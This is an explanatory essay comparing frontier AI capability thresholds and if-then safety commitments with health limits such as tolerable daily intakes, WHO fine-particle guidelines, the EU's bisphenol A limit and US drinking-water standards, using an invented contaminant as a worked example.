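# Capability risk thresholds that nearly every frontier AI model crosses, compared with health limits that most people exceed

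## What is a threshold, and what follows when it is exceeded?

In risk control, a threshold is a stated level of exposure or capability at which something should change. Health agencies have set thresholds for chemicals in food, water and air for decades. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have also set thresholds, for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Exceedance means being above a threshold, whether or not that breaks any rule.

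Some thresholds are exceeded by nearly everyone. In 2019, more than 90 per cent of the world's people lived where fine particles in the air exceeded the level that the World Health Organization then recommended, as WHO (2021) noted on the day it published a stricter one. AI developers now treat one leading model after another as having crossed a threshold they set for dangerous capabilities. Under such universal exceedance, a threshold hardly distinguishes one case from another. Whether it is still useful depends on its purpose, and the two fields set thresholds for different purposes and in different ways.

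### Hazard, exposure and risk

*Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, an explainer from the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), distinguishes three terms that people confuse in ordinary speech. A hazard is the potential to do harm, exposure is contact with the hazard, and risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A tiger is always a hazard because it can kill a person, but it poses little risk to zoo visitors, who never come within its reach, and a great risk to someone who meets it in the wild.

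The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) glossary entry *exposure* defines exposure to a substance as the amount that a person or population takes in over a certain time. Health limits mostly restrict this amount, because a regulator can reduce how much arsenic reaches people but cannot make it less poisonous.

### A tolerable intake, worked through

The tolerable daily intake (TDI) is the amount of a substance that a person can take in every day for life without appreciable health risk. The International Programme on Chemical Safety's manual *Assessing Human Health Risks of Chemicals* (1994), sponsored by WHO and two other United Nations bodies, describes the standard way to calculate it.

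Take an invented food contaminant and call it brellin. Toxicologists feed it to groups of rats for most of their lives, at 10, 30 or 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and keep an untreated group for comparison. Rats in all the dosed groups develop liver damage and the untreated rats do not. The lowest dose with a measurable harmful effect is therefore 10 milligrams. The toxicologists divide that dose by three uncertainty factors:

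- 10, because even the lowest dose did harm, so the harmless dose lies somewhere below it;
- 10, because people may be more sensitive than rats;
- 10, because some people are more sensitive than the average person.

10 mg ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.01 mg per kilogram of body weight per day

An adult who weighs 70 kilograms could thus take in 0.7 milligrams of brellin a day.

The two factors for differences between species and between people make up the combined factor of 100 that Lehman and Fitzhugh proposed for animal studies in 1954. The other factor was needed only because the study was poor. If the toxicologists had included a group at 3 milligrams and found those rats healthy, they would have divided 3 by 100 and set the limit at 0.03 milligrams. The limit would then be three times as high, even though Brellin would be just as poisonous.

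Better knowledge of the body can also change the TDI. The International Programme on Chemical Safety splits the rat-to-human factor into 4, for differences in how the body absorbs and clears a substance, and 2.5, for differences in how strongly the tissues react. If experiments showed that people absorb and clear brellin just as rats do, the 4 would become 1 and the original TDI would rise from 0.01 to 0.04. The Programme prefers the term "uncertainty factor" to the older "safety factor" because the size of the divisor reflects how much toxicologists do not know. It considers the result precise to one significant figure at best, and even less precise when the factors multiply to 1,000, as they do here.

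Suppose diet surveys show that the average person takes in 0.02 milligrams per kilogram a day. That is double the TDI, but 500 times below the dose that damaged the rats' livers. We can't tell from these figures whether anyone is ill. If people are ten times as sensitive as rats, the most sensitive people are ten times as sensitive again, and the harmless dose for a rat is a tenth of the lowest dose in the study, then harm to the most sensitive people begins just above 0.01, and they are already past that point. If none of these assumptions holds, the margin is still very large. It is only certain that the average person's intake has halved the margin toxicologists allowed for what they didn't know.

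### Limits from evidence and limits from what is possible

A TDI is a health-based limit, which toxicologists derive only from evidence of harm, without considering cost or practicality. A feasibility-based limit is the level that available technology and money can achieve.

American drinking-water law uses both kinds of threshold. For each contaminant it regulates, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first sets an unenforceable goal, which is the highest level at which it expects no harm to anyone's health, with a margin of safety. EPA ignores the limits of detection and treatment technology when it sets this goal, and acknowledges that water systems sometimes cannot meet it. EPA then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as is feasible with the best available treatment, taking cost into account.

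For a contaminant like brellin, EPA would calculate a health-based goal by multiplying the tolerable intake by body weight, dividing by the amount of water a person drinks in a day, and multiplying by the share of total exposure that comes from water. With 70 kilograms, 2 litres and a share of 20 per cent, the goal comes to 0.07 milligrams per litre. If the best affordable filters can only reduce brellin to 0.2, the enforceable limit will be about 0.2. A town whose water contains 0.15 would then meet the legal limit even though its water has roughly twice the health-based goal.

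EPA sets a health-based goal of zero for disease-causing microbes, since swallowing a single one may be enough to cause illness, and for carcinogens that have no dose it considers safe. Any trace of these exceeds the goal. The International Programme on Chemical Safety does not give guidance values for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging genes, reasoning that any figure would require a social and political judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Evidence of harm alone therefore does not always determine a threshold.

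### The if-then commitment in AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Most companies that build such models have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model: filters against misuse, limits on access, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A capability threshold is an ability, described in the framework, that calls for stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The survey lists twelve companies with such policies, and nine of the policies include capability thresholds.

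A threshold is usually part of a conditional promise that if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. In the detailed example in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting such advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can.

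The form was politically attractive because people who expected dangerous models within months could sign the same sentence as people who expected none for decades. The developer of a harmless model would also pay for little more than the testing. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2024 that even the best models then available probably fell short of X. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models and the first to publish a framework, likewise describes its original policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not yet exist at the time of writing.

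Like toxicologists, developers also leave a margin, drawing the line where it will be crossed before anyone has demonstrated harm. Their tests generally use easier tasks than the one that worries them, so a good score shows only that the model may be close to the threshold. Some companies have committed to act at that point without waiting for proof.

A tolerable daily intake (TDI) limits exposure, whereas a capability threshold describes how dangerous a model could be before safeguards are taken into account. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two thresholds. When a model crosses an "enabling capability threshold", the developer assesses it more closely and strengthens its safeguards. The developer then asks whether the model, with those safeguards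 working, also meets an "acceptable deployment threshold", meaning that the remaining risk is low enough for release. The deployment threshold is closer to a health limit because it concerns the danger that reaches the public, and a model can meet it even when it is far above the capability threshold.

### What exceedance can mean

Exceeding a threshold may mean that somebody has broken a rule. For example, a water system breaks a rule when it delivers water with more of a contaminant than EPA's enforceable limit allows, and the authorities can act against it.

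Exceeding a threshold may instead oblige someone to act, in which case the only fault is failing to do so. For example, one of EPA's standards for fluoride in American drinking water is a guideline that a water system may lawfully exceed, but a system that exceeds it must notify the public.

Other thresholds serve only as warnings. The WHO air quality guidelines, for example, are not binding on governments. The executive summary of WHO (2021) links exceeding them to important risks to public health but leaves the choice of policies to the countries concerned. Similarly, a person who exceeds the TDI for brellin breaks no rule and triggers no procedure.

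The amount by which a threshold is exceeded can also show how far there is to go to reach a goal. WHO offers its guidelines as a reference for assessing "whether, and how much" a population's exposure gives cause for concern, and it adds looser interim targets that heavily polluted places can meet first. If a city halves its pollution but remains above the guideline, the guideline still helps measure its progress. COMEAP, the British government's expert committee on the health effects of air pollution, considers the 2021 values suitable as long-term targets and stresses that pollution below them still does harm. On that view, further cuts are worthwhile even in a city that already meets the guideline.

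Exceeding a threshold can mean several of these things at once. The town with 0.15 milligrams of brellin per litre has broken no rule, but it has received a warning, and it knows it must roughly halve the concentration to reach the goal.

An air-quality guideline warns of risk and provides a standard to measure against, whereas a capability threshold is almost by definition a trigger for action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists its thresholds as capabilities that "would call for heightened mitigations", and a model that reaches one puts the company in breach only if the promised safeguards are missing. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the earliest version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next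 level. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies it reviewed. These frameworks began as voluntary documents, so a developer that ignored such a condition would first of all be breaking its own commitment.

When a city is reported to be above the WHO guideline, readers should therefore ask how far above it is and what the government is doing. When an AI model is reported to have crossed a danger threshold, they should ask whether the safeguards are in place and whether they work.

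### When nearly everyone is above the line

When everyone exceeds a threshold, each of these meanings runs into a different problem. If everybody breaks a rule, the regulator must either choose whom to punish or abandon the rule, and neither serves the rule's purpose. A trigger that every frontier model has set off has arguably worked, since it was meant to bring in safeguards. But it cannot go off again, and it is not obvious what will then alert a developer that its next model needs stronger protection than its last. A warning that applies to everybody may be accurate without leading anyone to act.

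How far a city exceeds a health guideline seems to remain informative even when most cities exceed it. A city at twice the guideline still differs from one at ten times the guideline, and both can track whether they are getting closer to it. Capability thresholds lack this kind of measure. Developers define most of them in words, with phrases such as "significantly help", and there is no agreed unit for how far a model is past one. The Frontier Model Forum describes estimates of frontier AI risk as more qualitative than those in established fields such as nuclear engineering. Where developers do give numbers, the estimates are often based on expert opinion because there is no historical record to count from.

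## How do health bodies arrive at limits that almost everyone exceeds?

Nearly everyone exceeds both the WHO guideline for fine particles in air and the European limit for bisphenol A, a chemical in food packaging. WHO based its guideline on studies that followed people for years and recorded their deaths, whereas the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) based its limit on a change in the immune cells of young mice. This difference in evidence largely determines how much exceeding each limit tells us about harm.

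### Fine particles: how low does the evidence go?

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are no more than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to enter the bloodstream. They come mainly from burning fossil fuels. From 2005 WHO recommended an annual average of no more than 10 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), and in 2021 it cut that to 5.

The evidence came from cohort studies, in which researchers follow a large group of people, estimate each person's exposure to pollution, and compare death rates at different exposure levels. Chen and Hoek reviewed these studies for WHO and pooled 25 of them. According to WHO's account of how it derived the limit, deaths from all causes other than accidents rose by 8 per cent for every additional 10 µg/m³, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 9 per cent.

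The cohort studies show no harmless level of air pollution, so WHO could not start from one and set its limit lower, as toxicologists prefer to do for a food contaminant. In the studies that included very clean air, the risk generally kept falling in a straight line as the air got cleaner, or fell even faster at the lowest concentrations. An analysis of 41 cohorts from around the world found a nearly straight-line relationship between concentration and risk from 80 µg/m³ down to 2.4 µg/m³, the lowest concentration in its data.

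WHO's experts therefore looked for the lowest concentration at which they could still be confident of an effect. For each cohort, they took the 5th percentile of exposure, the level that 95 per cent of participants exceeded. Too few participants fall below that level to show much about effects there. The five lowest values were 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 4.8 and 6.7 µg/m³, averaging 4.2.

Of those five studies, the one with a 5th percentile of 6.7 found no effect of fine particles on mortality, and the one with 4.8 found no evidence of an effect below 8. WHO replaced these two studies with the next two, whose 5th percentiles were 7.1 and 7.8, repeated the calculation, and got 4.9. It concluded that the guideline should be no more than 5.

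Similar calculations for deaths from circulatory disease, respiratory disease and lung cancer gave starting points between 4.0 and 6.2. When Chen and Hoek added studies published after their main search, the pooled estimate for all deaths did not change. The figure of 5 therefore looks fairly stable, but averaging five studies is a convention, and averaging only the three lowest would have given 3.2.

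The experts also had to decide how large an increase in deaths should count, and they chose to count any increase. WHO calculates that a population breathing 10 µg/m³ has about 4 per cent more deaths than one breathing 5. If the experts had accepted an increase of that size, they could have kept the old guideline of 10.

WHO defines its guideline levels as the lowest exposures for which there is evidence of harm. For PM2.5 that is 5 µg/m³, the bottom of the range in which researchers have seen extra deaths. WHO did not divide this figure to add a safety margin, as regulators do for a TDI, so the guideline is not a safe level. The evidence is thinner below 5 µg/m³, but nobody has shown that the air is harmless there.

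COMEAP adds that individuals may have thresholds even if the population as a whole has none. People probably differ in how much pollution they can tolerate, and the same person may tolerate less in old age or illness. If some people's tolerance is close to zero, deaths in the population will rise from the very lowest concentrations, even though many people could breathe the same air without harm.

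### Where the 99 per cent comes from

In April 2022 WHO reported that 99 per cent of people breathe air that exceeds its pollution limits. According to UN News' *Almost everyone now breathing polluted air, warns WHO*, the agency arrived at this figure by mathematical modelling, using pollution data from 80 per cent of the world's urban areas. More than 6,000 cities in 117 countries were monitoring their air by then, up from 1,100 cities in 91 countries a decade earlier. The figure is still an estimate, because most people do not live near a monitor and their exposure has to be modelled.

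The new guidelines also contributed to the figure. In 2019, more than 90 per cent of people already lived where PM2.5 exceeded the old guideline. WHO then halved that guideline and cut the one for nitrogen dioxide, a gas from traffic, to a quarter of its former level. These cuts probably put most of the remaining people above a limit without any change in the air they breathed.

The percentage of people above the guideline also hides large differences in risk. It includes people in a town at 6 µg/m³, where WHO's slope implies less than 1 per cent more deaths than at the guideline, and people in a city at 35 µg/m³, WHO's loosest interim target, where the slope implies 24 per cent more.

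### Bisphenol A: from a mouse's spleen to 0.2 nanograms

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make polycarbonate, a hard clear plastic, and the epoxy resins that line food cans. Small residues pass into food. EFSA set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in 2006 and lowered it to a temporary 4 micrograms, or 4,000 nanograms, in 2015. After reviewing newer studies, its expert panel concluded that the limit should be 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower than the 2015 figure (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*).

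In the key experiment, published in 2016, Luo and colleagues gave pregnant mice BPA in drinking water, at about 475, 4,750 or 47,500 nanograms per kilogram a day, from the start of pregnancy until the pups were three weeks old. The share of Th17 cells in the offspring's spleens went up. These immune cells promote inflammation and are involved in diseases such as psoriasis and some forms of asthma.

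EFSA's panel fitted a curve to the results and estimated the dose that would raise the share of Th17 cells by 40 per cent, which it chose based on how much the cells vary among healthy people. To allow for statistical error, it used the lower end of the confidence interval, 530 nanograms. It then converted the mouse dose into a human one. In the data the panel used, people who swallow BPA end up with far more of the active chemical in their blood than mice given the same dose per kilogram, so a person would need only about a sixty-fifth of the dose to reach the same exposure.

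530 ng × 0.0155 = 8.2 ng per kg of body weight per day

8.2 ng ÷ (2.5 × 10 × 2) = 0.16 ng, which EFSA rounded to 0.2

The 2.5 is the usual factor for tissue sensitivity, and the 10 is the usual factor for differences between people. The calculation omits the usual factor of 4 because the conversion had already accounted for how the body handles BPA.

To set the last factor, the 2, the panel took the unusual step of asking its members how likely it was that some other relevant effect begins at a dose even lower than 8.2 nanograms. Their averaged answer was between 57 and 73 per cent, which the panel considered too high to ignore. It chose a factor that would lower the 8.2 nanograms to its median estimate, at which the true value was as likely to lie above as below, so the 2 added no margin of safety beyond the panel's best guess.

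The calculations do not show that a surge of caution caused the fall from 4,000 nanograms to 0.2. The *Supplementary statement to the COT's position paper on bisphenol A (BPA)* (2026), by the Committee on Toxicity, which advises the British government on chemicals in food, compares EFSA's two derivations with one that Germany's BfR published in 2023.

| | EFSA, 2015 | EFSA, 2023 | BfR, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
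| Effect | Heavier kidneys in mice | More Th17 cells in mice | Fewer sperm in rats |
| Dose in animals (ng/kg a day) | 8,960,000 | 530 | 26,000 and 50,000, from two studies |
| Conversion to a human dose | × 0.068 | × 0.0155 | × 0.2 to 1.55 |
| Allowance for uncertainty | ÷ 150 | ÷ 50 | Low end of a calculated range |
| Tolerable daily intake (ng/kg) | 4,000 | 0.2 | 200 |

EFSA's starting dose in mice fell about 17,000-fold between 2015 and 2023. The new conversion lowered the result roughly another fourfold. The uncertainty factor shrank from 150 to 50, which by itself would have tripled the limit. Nearly all of the change therefore came from treating a different and much more sensitive effect as harm.

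EFSA had no newer consumption figures, so it compared the BPA limit with intakes it had estimated in 2015. Average and high consumers of every age exceeded the limit by two to three orders of magnitude. The panel judged this gap too wide for the age of the data to matter, and concluded that BPA in food was a health concern for the whole population.

### The dispute over the mouse study

BfR and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both rejected the new limit. EMA assesses medicines for the EU, and BPA can leach into them from their packaging. EU law requires agencies that cannot settle such a disagreement to publish a joint account of it. In their joint account (EMA, 2023), EFSA and EMA agree on what happened to the mice but disagree on whether it counts as harm.

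A rise in Th17 cells is an intermediate endpoint, a change in the body that may lead to illness. Asthma and infertility are apical endpoints, the illness or condition itself. EMA will base a limit on an intermediate endpoint only if direct evidence places it on the causal path to the illness, and EMA found no such evidence here. EFSA replied that its definition of an adverse effect, which comes from WHO, does not require an apical endpoint. It argued that the evidence as a whole can establish the link even if no single study follows animals from the cell change to the disease. It conceded that Th17 cells do not directly cause the common type of allergy that works through IgE antibodies, but pointed to their role in psoriasis and asthma.

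The agencies' ordinary work probably explains some of this. A company that wants to sell a medicine sends EMA studies that follow standard guidelines and are designed to detect illness and calculate doses. EFSA had to judge a chemical already on the market from whatever anyone had published, including academic experiments on mechanisms.

BfR shared EMA's objection, and its *Bisphenol A in everyday products* (2023) adds that the mice with more Th17 cells were healthy and showed no inflammation. American government researchers had given rats BPA from the womb to age two and tested for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system. They found no harm, even at a dose 125 million times EFSA's new limit. When EMA raised the rat study, EFSA replied that the researchers had not looked at Th17 cells in mice. That is true, but it answers the objection only if mice resemble people more closely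 than rats do in this respect, which nobody has shown.

BfR also doubted the doses in the key experiment. Luo's team kept the mice in polycarbonate cages, which can themselves release BPA, and gave them feed that nobody had tested for it. The mice may have taken in more BPA than the researchers recorded, so the dose that produced the effect may have been higher than 530 nanograms. The Committee on Toxicity's *EFSA 2023 re-evaluation of the risk to public health from bisphenol A* (2023), a background paper for the British committee, summarises EFSA's reply. EFSA said that it had considered contamination both when it rated the study and when it assessed the overall uncertainty, and that more recent experiments had confirmed the effect.

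BfR also disputed how EFSA converted mouse doses to human doses. The conversion factor of 0.0155 depends on an experiment that measured BPA in the blood of mice after a single dose. BfR objected that the chemical was detectable in only one or two animals at each time point, and only during the first hour. Two other experiments followed mice for 24 hours and gave very different results. EFSA had set those aside because the doses were so high that the animals' bodies might have processed BPA differently. BfR thought EFSA's choice of experiment alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low.

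Correcting it would still have left people over the limit, though, because a limit 10 to 100 times higher would be 2 to 20 nanograms, far below what people were estimated to consume. Setting aside the Th17 cells might not have brought people under the limit either. Lambré and colleagues found effects on sperm movement, egg follicles and uric acid at doses no more than seven times higher, so EFSA's method would still have led to a limit of little more than 1 nanogram. EMA and BfR had to reject those experiments as well, and largely did. EMA argued that rodents can compensate for slower sperm and that a lower follicle count in one mouse study does not show reduced fertility. BfR noted that the researchers who counted the follicles had not reported being blinded to which mice had received BPA.

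BfR based its own limit on two experiments in which male rats produced fewer sperm. For each experiment it calculated a range of possible limits, rather than applying one conversion factor and one divisor. The ranges were 140 to 39,000 nanograms and 200 to 78,000 nanograms. BfR took the average of the two lower ends, about 200 nanograms. It considers this intake safe for 99 per cent of people, with 95 per cent confidence.

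Other authorities have mostly sided against EFSA. In June 2026 the Committee on Toxicity adopted BfR's figure, which it called highly but not excessively conservative. It accepted that BPA affects the immune system but found no study that traced the change in Th17 cells to disease at doses relevant to people. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration saw no reason to change its much more relaxed position. But the perspective article *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* supports the 20,000-fold cut and the use of early biological markers of chronic disease. The tolerable intakes that authorities have set for BPA over the years differ by a factor of 250,000. The German Senate Commission on Food Safety, in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, names the choice of studies as one of the main reasons.

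### One intake, two verdicts

BfR estimates that adults take in 130 to 410 nanograms of BPA per kilogram of body weight a day. It started from EFSA's 2015 estimate of intake from all sources and subtracted the amount absorbed through the skin from till receipts, because an EU ban on BPA in receipt paper took effect in 2020.

| Adult intake | Compared with EFSA's limit (0.2 ng/kg) | Compared with BfR's limit (200 ng/kg) |
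|---|---|---|
| 130 ng/kg a day | 650 times the limit | 0.65 times the limit |
| 410 ng/kg a day | 2,050 times the limit | 2.05 times the limit |

Every adult in this range is far above EFSA's tolerable intake. The same adults, with the same diets, range from within BfR's limit to about twice it.

The intake figures are uncertain. They rest on data from 2008 to 2012, and measurements of BPA's breakdown products in urine suggested that EFSA's original estimate was two to four times too high. If that correction also holds for BfR's reduced range, adults took in roughly 30 to 200 nanograms. Practically everyone would then be within BfR's limit, but everyone would still exceed EFSA's by a factor of more than 100. Better intake data could therefore settle whether Europeans exceed BfR's limit, but would probably not change the finding that they exceed EFSA's. The EU has since banned BPA from materials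 that touch food, which should lower intakes.

### Why the whole population ends up above the line

Researchers have found effects at lower and lower doses, partly because they have started studying those doses. WHO could lower its air quality guideline because cohort studies in countries with fairly clean air reported harm at concentrations that earlier researchers had not examined. With BPA, scientists also began to measure subtler effects, moving from the weight of a kidney to the proportion of one type of cell in the spleen.

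When a limit falls for this reason, exceeding it can be strong evidence of harm if the effect is plainly harmful and researchers saw it in people at ordinary exposures. Fine particles meet both conditions, because the studies found extra deaths among people breathing the air where they lived. A town at 10 µg/m³ is well inside the range where the studies found those deaths, although no one can say which residents the particles will kill. The evidence for EFSA's BPA limit meets neither condition. The effect is a change in healthy mice, and the panel did not rate any effect of BPA as likely based on human studies.

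A limit can also be calculated so cautiously that everyone exceeds it, and exceeding it for that reason alone is weak evidence of harm. EFSA and EMA jointly state that exceeding a tolerable daily intake does not necessarily lead to illness, because much depends on how far and for how long a person exceeds it. The WHO guideline includes hardly any caution of this kind, while BfR's limit includes a great deal because it is based on the lowest values in ranges that extend hundreds of times higher. An adult at twice BfR's limit therefore has little reason for alarm.

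EFSA's limit is a harder case. BfR accused EFSA of making worst-case assumptions at every step, and the most visible allowance is the factor of 50. Even without that factor, adult intakes are 16 to 50 times the 8.2 nanograms that EFSA regarded as the human equivalent of the mouse dose. EFSA's figures therefore leave no gap for BPA, whereas the average consumer of brellin still had a 500-fold gap. The exceedance is serious if EFSA is right about both the Th17 cells and the conversion from mice, but an error in either would remove much of the apparent danger. Most of the authorities that have checked EFSA's reasoning think it is wrong about the cells.

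Exposure was also widespread long before anyone derived these limits. Manufacturers produce about 10 million tonnes of BPA a year, and people take it in mainly with food, but also through the skin and from air and dust. *Risk assessment of food contact materials* (Ramírez, Merkel and colleagues, 2023) calls this contact "ubiquitous and continuous". The calculation of a health-based limit ignores existing exposure, so the limit can fall below what everyone already consumes. With fine particles, the method almost guarantees that outcome, because WHO chose the cohorts with the cleanest air and, within each, started from a concentration that 95 per cent of participants exceeded.

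Widespread exposure to something is not evidence that it does harm, but it makes any harm larger in total. A 4 per cent rise in deaths would be hard to notice in one small town, but WHO attributes 4.2 million deaths worldwide to outdoor air pollution. EMA noted that Europeans have far more BPA in their urine than they would if they kept to EFSA's limit, and argued that such widespread exposure was a further reason to doubt that these tiny amounts matter.

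Harm from BPA could be hard to detect, although the argument that serious damage at a thousandth of ordinary intake would have been noticed by now has some appeal. Asthma and psoriasis are common and have many causes, and because everyone is exposed, there is no group without BPA for comparison. Researchers can only compare people who take in more with people who take in less, which requires good measurements of a chemical that the body clears quickly. Such studies have so far contradicted one another. According to the Committee on Toxicity's summary of its position, BfR criticises the mouse experiment but accepts that no definite conclusion about effects in people is possible without reliable human studies, such as ones using repeated 24-hour urine samples.

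## What did regulators do with limits that could not be met?

WHO and EFSA publish health limits, but governments decide what a water company or factory must change and by when, and courts can hold governments to the limits they choose. When a health limit could not be met, some governments set a second, enforceable limit beside it. Others moved toward it in stages, or kept it and extended the deadline. American regulators have also replaced health limits with standards based on the best pollution controls already in use and, for lead, with a figure taken from children's blood tests. The EU stopped looking for a workable limit on bisphenol A and banned it from food packaging.

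### A goal of zero and a limit above it

American water law lets EPA set an enforceable limit further from its health goal than feasibility alone requires, as it did for arsenic. For decades the limit for arsenic in drinking water was 50 micrograms per litre, a figure that dated from 1942. In January 2001 EPA set the goal at zero, as it does for carcinogens with no known safe dose, and cut the enforceable limit to 10 micrograms from January 2006. EPA had found that large water systems could feasibly reach 3, but it chose 10 under a 1996 amendment that allows a looser limit where the benefits of the feasible one would not justify its costs.

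Water that meets the limit still carries a substantial risk. Later in 2001, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, estimated that drinking water with 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre over a lifetime would give about 3 in every 1,000 people bladder or lung cancer.

Exposure did fall, in large part because of the rule. *The effect of the Environmental Protection Agency maximum contaminant level on arsenic exposure in the USA from 2003 to 2014* (Nigra, Sanchez, Nachman and colleagues, 2017) used urine samples from a national health survey and adjusted for arsenic from food. A marker of arsenic intake fell by 17 per cent over the decade among people on public water, but did not change among people with private wells, which the limit does not cover. A general shift in diet or laboratory practice would probably have affected both groups.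 The paper estimates that the reduction, if it lasts, will prevent 200 to 900 cases of lung and bladder cancer a year.

PFOA and PFOS are PFAS, or "forever chemicals", extremely durable compounds that manufacturers used in non-stick coatings, stain-proof fabrics and firefighting foam. In June 2022 EPA issued advisory levels for drinking water of 0.004 parts per trillion for PFOA and 0.02 for PFOS, but laboratories could not reliably measure either chemical below about 4 parts per trillion. Any reliable reading for PFOA was therefore at least about a thousand times the advisory level, and a water company whose tests found nothing could not tell whether its water exceeded the levels.

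Those advisories were not binding. In April 2024 EPA issued binding limits along with new health goals, as the National Law Review notes. The health goal for both chemicals is zero, but the limit for each is 4.0 parts per trillion, the lowest concentration that EPA thought laboratories across the country could measure reliably.

Unlike a goal of zero, a limit of 4.0 can separate water systems that need to reduce their PFAS from those that don't. EPA estimated that 6 to 10 per cent of the 66,000 systems under the rule, or roughly 4,000 to 6,600, might have to make reductions, according to Water Finance & Management's *EPA extends PFAS compliance deadline in new proposals*. The rest already met the limit, although hardly any could have proved that they met the goal. The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, had argued for limits of 10.

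EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026) proposes to keep both limits but move the compliance date from April 2029 to April 2031 for water systems that ask. *EPA Proposes Two New Rulemakings Set to Shape Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that systems with more than 12 parts per trillion would have to take short-term measures to reduce exposure in the meantime. In practice, 12 would become a temporary third threshold, at three times the legal limit.

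A companion proposal would repeal the 2024 limits for three other PFAS and for certain mixtures. EPA had already asked a federal appeals court to strike these limits down, arguing that the agency had skipped required steps for public comment when it adopted them. The court refused in January 2026 to strike them down without a full hearing, and heard oral argument on 18 September, according to the timeline in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. Jones (2026) reported in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* that EPA had finalised neither proposal by 21 November, so the 2024 requirements still stood.

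Americans' exposure to PFOS and PFOA had fallen steeply long before the drinking-water limits, so the limits cannot explain that decline. In national surveys, average blood levels of PFOS fell by more than 85 per cent between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018, and those of PFOA by more than 70 per cent. 3M, the main American manufacturer of PFOS, began to phase it out in 2000, and the other large producers phased out PFOA by 2015. The limits matter where the chemicals are already in the groundwater, because PFAS hardly break down and ending production does not clean a contaminated well.

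### Interim targets for dirty air

In 2005 WHO published a guideline of 10 µg/m³ for fine particles, with interim targets of 35, 25 and 15. When it lowered the guideline to 5 in 2021, it kept those three targets and made 10 the fourth. Governments have since written most of these figures into law.

| Annual average of PM2.5 | WHO's term for it | A government that adopted it as a limit |
|---|---|---|
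| 35 µg/m³ | Interim target 1 | China, in 2012 |
| 25 µg/m³ | Interim target 2 | EU, binding from 2015 |
| 15 µg/m³ | Interim target 3 | United States, in 1997 |
| 10 µg/m³ | Interim target 4 | EU, binding from 2030 |
| 5 µg/m³ | Guideline | None of these three |

China gives the best evidence that a reachable target can drive change. Beijing's PM2.5 averaged about 90 µg/m³ in 2013, eighteen times the present guideline. That September the national government ordered the city to reduce its average to about 60 by 2017, and it reached 58. In 2021 it averaged 33 and met the national limit of 35 for the first time. *Drivers of improved PM2.5 air quality in China from 2013 to 2017* by Zhang, Zheng, Tong and colleagues (2019) found that the concentration the average person in China breathed fell from 62 to 42 µg/m³ over those years. It attributed most of the fall to emission cuts, chiefly from stricter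 standards for industry, better industrial boilers and cleaner household fuel, and only a small part to the weather.

The targets came with orders to close or refit particular plants, so nobody can separate the effect of the targets from that of the orders. Still, officials needed a figure to plan towards, and they could not have worked out from a guideline of 10 how much to do by 2017.

Europe had the opposite problem. Its legal limit for fine particles, 25 µg/m³, had become so easy to meet that it put little pressure on anyone. The European Environment Agency estimated that in 2022 less than 1 per cent of the EU's urban population lived with levels above that limit, while 96 per cent lived with levels above WHO's guideline. Deaths that the agency attributes to fine particles above WHO's guideline had still fallen by 45 per cent since 2005. EU rules on emissions from vehicles, power stations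 and factories probably explain more of this fall than the limit does, since they applied in clean cities as well as dirty ones.

In 2024 the EU adopted a new directive that lowers the limit to 10 µg/m³ from January 2030. The European Parliament had voted for 5 by 2035, but national governments would not accept that, and the two sides settled on 10, with a review by the end of 2030 and every five years afterwards. A government can postpone the deadline for an area to 2035 if its projections show that the area cannot comply, or as late as 2040 where mountains or climate trap the pollution or where many homes would need new heating. A government that postpones must produce a plan for cutting the pollution. People whose health suffers because the authorities broke the rules deliberately or negligently gain a right to seek compensation.

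The EU has made WHO's 2005 guideline binding 25 years after WHO published it and nine years after WHO replaced it with a figure half as high. The new limit's effects are not yet known.

### Cost stays out of the standard and enters the timetable

The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national air-quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". When EPA introduced its first standards for fine particles in 1997, the trucking industry and others argued that the agency should have weighed the costs. In Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards. States may still consider cost when they decide which sources of pollution to cut.

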